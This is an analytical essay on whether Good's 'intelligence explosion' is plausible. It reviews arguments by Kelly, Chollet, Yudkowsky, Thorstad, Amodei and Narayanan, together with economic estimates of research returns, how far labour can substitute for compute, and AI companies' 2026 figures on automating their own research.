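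Thinking is much harder to substitute for building and testing when the product is a chip or a robot. A designer can simulate a chip, but a factory still has to make it, and a new manufacturing process may fail for reasons that the simulation left out. A robot has to work with objects that slip, bend and break. For this reason, Yudkowsky expects a self-improving machine to prefer new algorithms and existing computers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that chips will keep improving at their historical rate. If they are right, the explosion could begin in software, but software improvements alone would have to take it a long way before it needed better hardware.

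### How far the substitution goes

None of these authors measures how many experiments a given gain in intelligence can replace. This number matters because, as thinking speeds up, any remaining waiting takes up most of the time. Suppose a research project is 90 percent thinking and 10 percent waiting for experiments. If the researchers think a thousand times faster, they finish the project slightly less than ten times faster. To finish it a thousand times faster, they would also have to cut the waiting by a factor of a thousand.

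Loosemore and Goertzel say that a machine 1,000 times as intelligent as a human might produce a thousand years of science in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor. They also say that the causes of an explosion interact in too many ways for any reliable conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with their view that an explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt".

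The best defence of this view is that nobody can measure how far better thinking could replace experiments by looking at laboratories designed for human researchers. Yudkowsky points out that while researchers think slowly, they have little reason to pay for instruments that work much faster than they do. Today's waiting times may therefore exaggerate how long a faster thinker would have to wait. He proposes turning each view of the intelligence explosion into explicit growth curves and comparing them with history, but he expects this to answer only a few questions, and only roughly.

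Even if waiting for experiments limited research on machine design to ten times its present speed, that pace would probably count as explosive in Good's sense.

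## The case that design also needs experiments, equipment and time

Other writers think that experiments and equipment would hold machines back much more than this. One of the earliest was the associate editor of the 1962 anthology, whose note to Good's essay doubted that high intelligence would bring quick progress on every scientific problem. His main example, psychical research, is an unfortunate one, because if telepathy does not exist, no amount of intelligence will discover how it works. But some improvements to machines could also be impossible, and a designer might spend years looking for a more economical artificial neuron without knowing whether one can exist.

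The editor's other doubt, about clues that people cannot put into machine language, also applies to machine design. An engineer who has spent ten years in a chip factory may well know things about the process that nobody has written down. A machine could learn from the factory too, so people need not keep this advantage forever, but the machine would need cameras and instruments and would have to wait while the factory ran.

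### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, named the opposite view in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. Kelly accepted that people would probably build a machine cleverer than themselves, quite possibly before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the next day.

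He was attacking a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices. Even this scenario requires physical work as well as thought, because laboratories have to make the proteins. It also assumes that both the proteins and the device work the first time.

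Kelly argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because it does not contain enough of the right data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argues that a machine could not think over all past experiments on nuclear fission and produce working fusion in a day, and that physicists 1,000 times as clever as today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they imitate, but people still have to check them against real cells and atoms, whose processes take their usual time.

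Kelly goes too far when he says that the physicists would learn nothing, because a better thinker can find things in old data that others missed. His conclusion is more moderate than his examples, since he expects a superhuman AI to speed up science, hopes the gain will be significant, and denies only that the discoveries would be instant. His argument counts against Good's 1962 prediction of giant strides in medicine every month, but less clearly against the explosion in machine design.

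None of Kelly's three examples is about designing machines, and some fields, such as mathematics, need hardly any physical tests. A defender of Good can say that machine design is one of these fields, at least while machines improve only their software. But AI research needs chip factories and long training runs, much as particle physics needs colliders.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet criticized Good's argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), which opens by quoting Good's passage. Chollet says the idea of an explosion comes from a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. Nine days later, Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

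Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes those of a world without any regularities, and nobody lives in one. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

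(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about two-thirds for heads. It does no better than guessing if the coin is fair. It can detect any steady bias, but not that heads and tails are alternating, which a person soon notices. A person is therefore more general than the rule in the kinds of world anyone is likely to meet. A machine could be more general than a person, and the theorem does not rule this out.

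Chollet argues more convincingly that intelligence depends on its situation. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use eight limbs, and he says that children who grow up in the wild cannot acquire language later. He infers that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience but points out that it may not need much. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and in three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

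This shows that experience can be easy to get, but Go is a special case. A computer can follow its exact rules perfectly, so each game was a flawless experiment that used almost no resources. The designer of a robot or a manufacturing process has no such simulator. Chollet's point therefore holds in a weaker form. How fast a machine improves will depend on how easily it can get the right experience, which varies from one kind of design to another.

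Chollet's weakest argument is that if intelligence alone brought power, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems. As Yudkowsky says, such people do not have brains 100 times as large as everyone else's, or 10,000 times as fast. Their brains are also unlikely to contain complex machinery that other people's lack. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, each found in half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the parts much, so any complex ability that evolved must be nearly universal. The differences between people are therefore a poor guide to what a machine could do.

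Chollet also objects to the picture of one machine designing the next. He thinks superhuman AI will be created by civilisation as a whole, with its billions of brains, books, mathematics and computers, and that such an AI could not build a better one alone, just as no person could. Yudkowsky answers that a single system can outdo a whole civilisation at a task, as computers did at chess and Go. Those examples are again games, and a better answer is that a machine could draw on civilisation too. It could read the same books and use the same computers, and if there were many copies, machines might come to do most of civilisation's research. Progress could then become much faster even if Chollet is right about how people invent things.

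Chollet's strongest argument is about friction. He says that science improves its own tools, yet its progress has been roughly linear, and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

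Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around such bottlenecks. That growth refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but it is weak evidence for an explosion, since an economy growing by 3 percent a year takes more than 23 years to double. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble, but he doesn't argue for this in the MIRI reply.

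The exchange comes closest to Good's premise when Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers, but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that AI might then progress 50 times faster instead of 1,000, because the researchers would have to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. By comparison, he thinks giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

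This is also an answer to Kelly, since it describes a field that needs computers but no laboratory. But the figure of 50 is a guess. If research were a fixed mix of thinking and waiting, faster thinkers could reach that figure only if waiting took up no more than about 2 percent of research time today. If waiting takes up more, the guess depends on how well researchers can do without large experiments.

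### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Chollet does not say how much friction there would be, but Thorstad argues that there would be enough to make an explosion improbable. He attributes to Good, Chalmers and Bostrom the view that self-improvement will make machines' general intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's future depends on them. Good fits this description less well than Bostrom does, because Good gave no growth curve. Thorstad questions only the growth, and grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

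He asks for very strong evidence of such growth and also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once people have caught the easy fish. He cites drug development, farming and computer chips as examples. He argues that cleverer researchers would still face this difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it. He accepts that machines would be better than people at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge.

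Thorstad is probably right that research would get harder, but machines would also get better at doing it. Suppose each improvement takes 5 percent more research than the one before, so the hundredth takes about 125 times as much as the first. If each improvement makes the machines 3 percent more productive as researchers, the hundredth takes nearly seven times as long as the first. If it makes them 10 percent more productive, the hundredth takes about 1 percent as long as the first. Thorstad notes that some models of an explosion already allow for falling research productivity. The dispute is over whether that productivity falls faster than the machines improve.

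Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. An algorithm's slowest parts limit its speed, just as waiting for experiments limits a research project. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware needs mines, factories and power. But his conclusion goes too far, because a process can become much faster before a bottleneck stops further gains.

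The physical limits he describes mostly concern chips. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes circuits harder to keep cool. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits would matter much less, at least at first, in a software-only loop, where AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

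The gains look slower on some scales than on others. People measure strength at chess and Go in Elo points, and each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Thorstad challenges defenders of an explosion to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The odds of winning would be such a measure, but they hardly measure general intelligence. Neither scale measures the program's ability to design programs, which is the ability Good's argument depends on.

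Thorstad then asks whether Chalmers and Bostrom have enough evidence to outweigh these doubts. Chalmers had compared Turing with an average human to show that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that growth would last through many generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did. This second objection applies to the machines that come after Good's first one, but not to the first, which by definition surpasses everyone at design.

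The fastest growth Bostrom describes requires machines to become easier to improve as they become more intelligent. He supports this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, assuming that each doubling took about the same effort. In one of his best points, Thorstad correctly points out that the effort rose greatly, so the history of chips suggests that improvement gets harder. He is less convincing about Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could gain a lot by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it, but no human has read more than a tiny part of it. An AI that knew all of it could connect facts that no one person has ever known together.

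Yudkowsky had already replied to arguments from limits in 2017, calling it a fallacy to treat something as harmless because it is bounded. A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. Thorstad's reasons make it very likely that growth would slow at some point, but not that it would slow before machines had far surpassed people. Thorstad can answer that those who predict the growth bear the burden of proof, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met it.

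### Intelligence as one input among several

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares intelligence to other inputs economists study, where more of one helps little if another is scarce, as when an air force with no spare planes gets extra pilots.

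Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five factors that would limit what they could do. His examples come mainly from biology and physics, so the right-hand column of the table adds a possible counterpart in machine design for each factor.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Possible counterpart in machine design |
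|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed | Factories take years to build |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between theories | Designers have run too few full-sized trials to choose between designs |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Designers cannot predict what a network will learn |
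| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | A new data centre needs permits |
| Physical laws | Computing needs a minimum energy for each bit erased | Chips overheat if their parts are too dense |

More copies of an AI help least when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Twenty month-long experiments that must be done in sequence take twenty months, whether one scientist plans them or a million do. A better scientist might need only five experiments, or find a quicker kind. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he expects it to find more and more ways round all of them except physical laws, for example by replacing experiments on live animals with tests in glassware, or by building a bigger particle accelerator.

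Amodei argues from the history of biology that intelligence can do a lot even in a field full of slow experiments. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes. This is good evidence that people overlook discoveries within their reach, but Amodei chose cases in which there was something to find.

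He discusses in a footnote machines that improve machines. He thinks powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He still expects AI to "get smarter quickly", but says factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. He is mostly concerned with science outside AI. His view is therefore more compatible with a version of the intelligence explosion Good predicted in 1965 than with the explosion in every science Good predicted in 1962.

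### Learning outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". They compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if its abilities continue to advance rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design cannot remove them.

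In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan explains one of these obstacles. Self-driving cars and programs that book travel have to encounter unusual situations in real use before they can learn to handle them. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan adds that errors matter more in some tasks than in others. A mistake in an AI's research report may do little harm, but an AI that shops can spend its owner's money on the wrong thing.

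Narayanan is clearer than most other critics of the explosion about what would persuade him. Cotra asks whether an AI could learn mostly from games, programming and simulations, then apply what it had learned to messier tasks, and he agrees that this would count against his view. She also describes AI systems inside AI companies that reach the level of a team leader, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. He says this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his mind.

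An AI that designs other AI systems can do much of its work inside the company that owns it, without having to win over cautious customers. Cotra worries most about a company that uses AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that the rest of the world feels the effects late and suddenly. Narayanan predicts that the effects elsewhere will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. His slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, distinguish developing new methods from building products, early adoption and later adaptation. An explosion in machine design could happen while new methods are being developed, before most of the delays that he and Kapoor emphasise.

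Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that bears on Good's definition, namely that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that teams of experts with simple tools can already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow. The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no particular reason to make people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that by human ability they mean what people can do with tools and training, not just with their brains.

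If they are right, no machine could far surpass everyone at *every* intellectual activity, so none would qualify as ultraintelligent. The rest of Good's argument would be mostly unaffected, because a machine could be no better than people at predicting elections and still be far better at designing machines.

### Whether the obstacles prevent an explosion

Chollet denies that there would be an explosion because he expects self-improvement to continue at the roughly steady pace it has always had. Thorstad thinks an explosion is possible in principle but too unlikely to deserve much confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, but their most persuasive arguments are about the use of AI and don't mainly target an explosion in design.

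Kelly and the 1962 editor give reasons to expect delay. Whether that defeats Good's argument depends on how long the delay is. If experiments limited machine design to twice its present pace, it would be hard to call the result an explosion, but the word would seem to fit if the limit were twenty times the present pace.

Some of the obstacles would hold up one kind of work but leave machines free to do another. If chips stopped improving, machines could still work on software. If customers adopted new products slowly, or medicine had to wait for clinical trials, machines could still design better machines. Amodei's factors are partly of this kind, because he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them. The obstacles that matter most to Good's argument are those that a designer of machines cannot avoid by working on something else. For AI software, the most likely one is the computing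 power needed to train and test each new design.

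## Evidence on how far AI research depends on thought and how far on compute

If compute is the input AI software designers can least do without, the two quantities that matter most to Good's argument are ones people can at least try to measure. One is the returns to research, which determine whether the improvements from one round of work are large enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next. The other is how well extra thinking can substitute for scarce compute. A software-only loop needs both to be favourable, because a million machine researchers would make little progress if they were all waiting for the same chips or if there were little left to discover.

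### The record of chip research

The best-known evidence on returns comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. The eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites comes from this study. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on the working paper, gives the fall as 6.8 percent a year, a rate that halves productivity about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues explain that chips kept improving because large increases in research effort offset the decline.

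The same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Under Moore's law, chip density doubles every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips twice as dense could run twice as many machine researchers, research effort would grow much faster than the problem got harder, though this loop would still have to wait for the denser chips to be manufactured.

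### A formula for the software-only loop

Software has no such delay, because a company can install a better program on the chips it already owns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their report for Forethought, describe the software-only loop with a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In symbols, let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much research the fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be the total research done so far:

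S = R^r

dR/dt = S

(This *r* is not the exponent in Ord's equation, which would be 2 − 1/*r* here, but both have their tipping point at 1.)

To double *S*, the machines have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). They also work twice as fast as they did before the last doubling. So each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling of software also doubles the machines' research output. When *r* is 1.25, total research has to grow by a factor of 1.74 for each doubling of software, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. When *r* is 0.8, total research has to grow by a factor of 2.38, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

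| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years | Keeps slowing |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | Keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | Infinite after 7.7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | Infinite after 3.4 months |

Nobody expects the infinities to happen, since software on a fixed stock of chips must have some limit. The row for 0.8 matters more to Good's claim, because software still improves a thousandfold in about two years even though progress slows from the start. That would easily count as explosive in his sense. If *r* is 0.5, the same improvement takes a lifetime.

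The one-month start is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and suggest that a huge automated workforce might cut this to a month or two.

### Estimates of r

To estimate *r*, researchers look at the past work of people. They count how often software doubled in efficiency and divide by the number of times research effort doubled. The data are poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, observes that frequent measurements of software research are the exception. Eth and Davidson's report collects these central estimates, all but the last of them from Epoch:

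| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

For image recognition, the uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the field closest to modern AI could be above or below 1. The estimate for algorithms in general is very rough. It divides the 28 percent annual improvement in the median class of algorithm by the growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees, about 7 percent a year, to get 4. Eth and Davidson themselves call the assumptions questionable.

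They then use judgement to raise the figures, because improvements in training combine with other improvements, such as better ways of prompting a finished system, and because efficiency does not capture new abilities. Each consideration might double *r*, which gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more compute every year, so some of their progress may have come from the extra chips. With the stock of chips fixed, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the fields, and the last one puts part of the range below 1.

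Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made new estimates for Epoch, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these estimates because paper counts can miss relevant research. For example, language models often use "residual connections", an idea inspired by computer vision research that a count of papers on language leaves out.

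They also tried measuring the research effort of one company, OpenAI. From late 2022, its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Compute probably accounted for about two-thirds of the company's research spending. With that weighting, research effort grew a little more than threefold a year, and *r* is about 0.96. This method has the opposite fault, because it ignores university research, which OpenAI's staff could read for free.

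Ho and Whitfill then consider what happens if automation multiplies the researchers but not the chips. Under one standard assumption about how researchers and chips combine, only the third of research effort that comes from labour can grow, so they divide every estimate of *r* by three, which brings all of them below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a more favourable result after making their own allowance for compute. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after an initial jump. Davidson also co-wrote the Forethought report, so this is partly a revision of the same estimate. I would not treat the 60 percent as a measurement. On these estimates *r* could be above or below 1, depending mostly on how much the growing supply of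 compute contributed to past progress.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. A bus company needs one driver for each bus even if drivers' wages double, so the elasticity is zero. A firm that digs trenches can use people with shovels or excavators, and if wages double it will use more excavators and fewer people.

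The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is 2, the firm uses four times as many machines per worker when wages double. If it is 0.5, the firm uses only 1.4 times as many. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

For AI research, the inputs are labour (*L*), which machines could supply, and the compute for experiments (*K*). The usual formula for research effort, with equal weights and an elasticity of σ, is:

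F = (½K^a + ½L^a)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ

(When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of the product of *K* and *L*.) The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases but compute does not.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

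If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers with compute held fixed only doubles the research, and no further increase would help. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity is above 1, whether a software-only loop leads to an explosion depends on the returns to research. An elasticity below 1 allows an explosion only if ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without any help from machines. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so in their view the possibility of an explosion depends mostly on the elasticity.

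One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If a company buys far more compute per employee whenever compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well inside the range where labour can replace compute.

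Whitfill and Wu also repeated the estimate using the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run, instead of its raw compute. The leading AI systems grew enormously over the years studied, and a researcher may have to test an idea at close to full size to know whether it works on the latest system. With this measure, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, more thought cannot make up for a shortage of experiments.

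The two results conflict because compute became cheaper while full-sized experiments became more expensive. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper but the leading system needs a hundred times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is measured in units of compute, they were shifting their spending towards something that had become cheaper, as happens when one input can substitute for another. But if it is measured in full-sized experiments, the input had become more expensive, and they spent more on it because they could not do without it.

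Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. The staff numbers do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of full-sized experiments constant for every company in every year. They admit that estimate "could be badly wrong". The first version is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When they used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

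The assumed fraction may not be right even for OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 percent went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public product. The two sources may define training differently, but by this estimate OpenAI used nine times as much compute on that other work as on final training runs, whereas the assumed fraction implies a third as much.

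### Small experiments and large systems

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large systems. Fairthorne warned Good about the same problem, the "scale effect" in small neural networks.

Eth and Davidson give a good example of small experiments standing in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading system in 2023, from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the compute. If every question were like that, a laboratory could run a thousand informative experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. But predicting how well a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new design will still beat the old one.

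Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence on the other side. By one estimate, improvements in algorithms made the initial training of small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year, but they made training at the largest scale about 2.5 times as efficient. So some of the most valuable ideas only pay off in large systems. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability depends on the quality of algorithms (*A*) and training compute (*T*) like this:

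C = min(A, T) × T

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. If AI research worked this way, brilliant designers with a fixed stock of chips would soon have algorithms they could not use. Cunningham and colleagues also give a less discouraging explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year, and they might have found different ideas if they had expected compute to stay fixed.

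The same issue limits Forethought's argument that better algorithms will let researchers run experiments with less compute. This is true for an experiment of a given size. But if better algorithms also make the leading system more capable for its compute, and researchers need to test ideas on something close to that system, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Whitfill and Wu make this point in a footnote, and it seems to me one of the most important in the debate. A laboratory avoids this limit only if it can learn what it needs from systems much less capable than its best.

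Recent theory has not removed the difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October, models how AI labour replaces human labour, and allows for machines that become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of research task. By design, the model excludes the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training stops the process.

### From a chip design to a working chip

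A company that cannot replace compute with thought could still use thought to design better chips, which would give it more compute. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing has halved about seven times with each doubling of total research spending, or about five times for the chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Davidson says these figures may be somewhat too high, but they are well above most estimates for software.

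Manufacturing delays the use of a new chip design. The finished design is a set of files, which a manufacturer uses to make masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The manufacturer then builds up the circuits on silicon wafers over many weeks, cuts up the wafers, and packages and tests the chips. If the tests reveal a fault in the design, the engineers correct it and repeat much of the process. A better designer would make fewer faulty attempts, but even a perfect design has to be manufactured once.

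If designing a chip takes 18 months and making and testing it takes six, designers who think a thousand times faster would get new chips only about four times as often. Unless they also sped up manufacturing and testing, each generation would take at least six months, so this loop could not produce the kind of singularity Ord describes.

The new chips also need buildings and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is very fast for something physical. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

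Machines could indirectly help provide the chips and data that AI research needs. In one model, better AI systems earn more money, which pays for more of both, and these produce better systems. But this loop can go no faster than construction and sales, so it would probably be slower than one that consists only of software.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

All these estimates of *r* and of the elasticity rest mainly on research that people did. By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the work, and the companies that make them had begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026)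 reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report on how much its researchers spend on such agents.

Every figure in the table comes from the company it describes. Cunningham and colleagues quote all but the last, which is from Willison's copy of the chart.

| Company | Measure | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers' estimates of how much its Claude models multiply their output | About 4 times | People judge their own speed badly |
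| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More code may not mean more discoveries |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's choice of what to do next in research beat a human researcher's | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models of 2025 | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that its internal coding agents use | Up 100-fold in six months | Measures use, not results |
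| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on AI | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Measures use, not results |

These figures are good evidence that companies find the systems useful, since they would hardly spend so much otherwise, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research. Workers have misjudged the benefit before. In a 2025 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

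OpenAI's figures also show that a machine uses compute to think. A human researcher can spend a week considering which experiment to run without using any chips, but ten thousand agents considering the same question use chips that could have run experiments. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between thinking and testing, so thought and compute are less separate for Good's machines than they were for the people who designed them.

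The agents look less capable in an outside test. NanoGPT is a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made its training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes METR's study of the contest. METR estimated that people worked roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

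This does not necessarily mean that the models were poor researchers, because people had already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. It clears those quickly and then stops being useful, however many robots the owner buys. If agents are like this, the returns to their research would fall much faster than the returns to human research. Later models might find harder improvements, but a test with six models cannot show how soon.

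### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate whether AI progress already feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate without more human labour or more compute. In their calculation, this happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. The returns to research, which is how much faster software improves for a given growth in research effort.
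2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability.
3. The number of points of capability gained when software becomes more efficient.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They put the returns at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They put the third number at 6.5, which means that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. The second number then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

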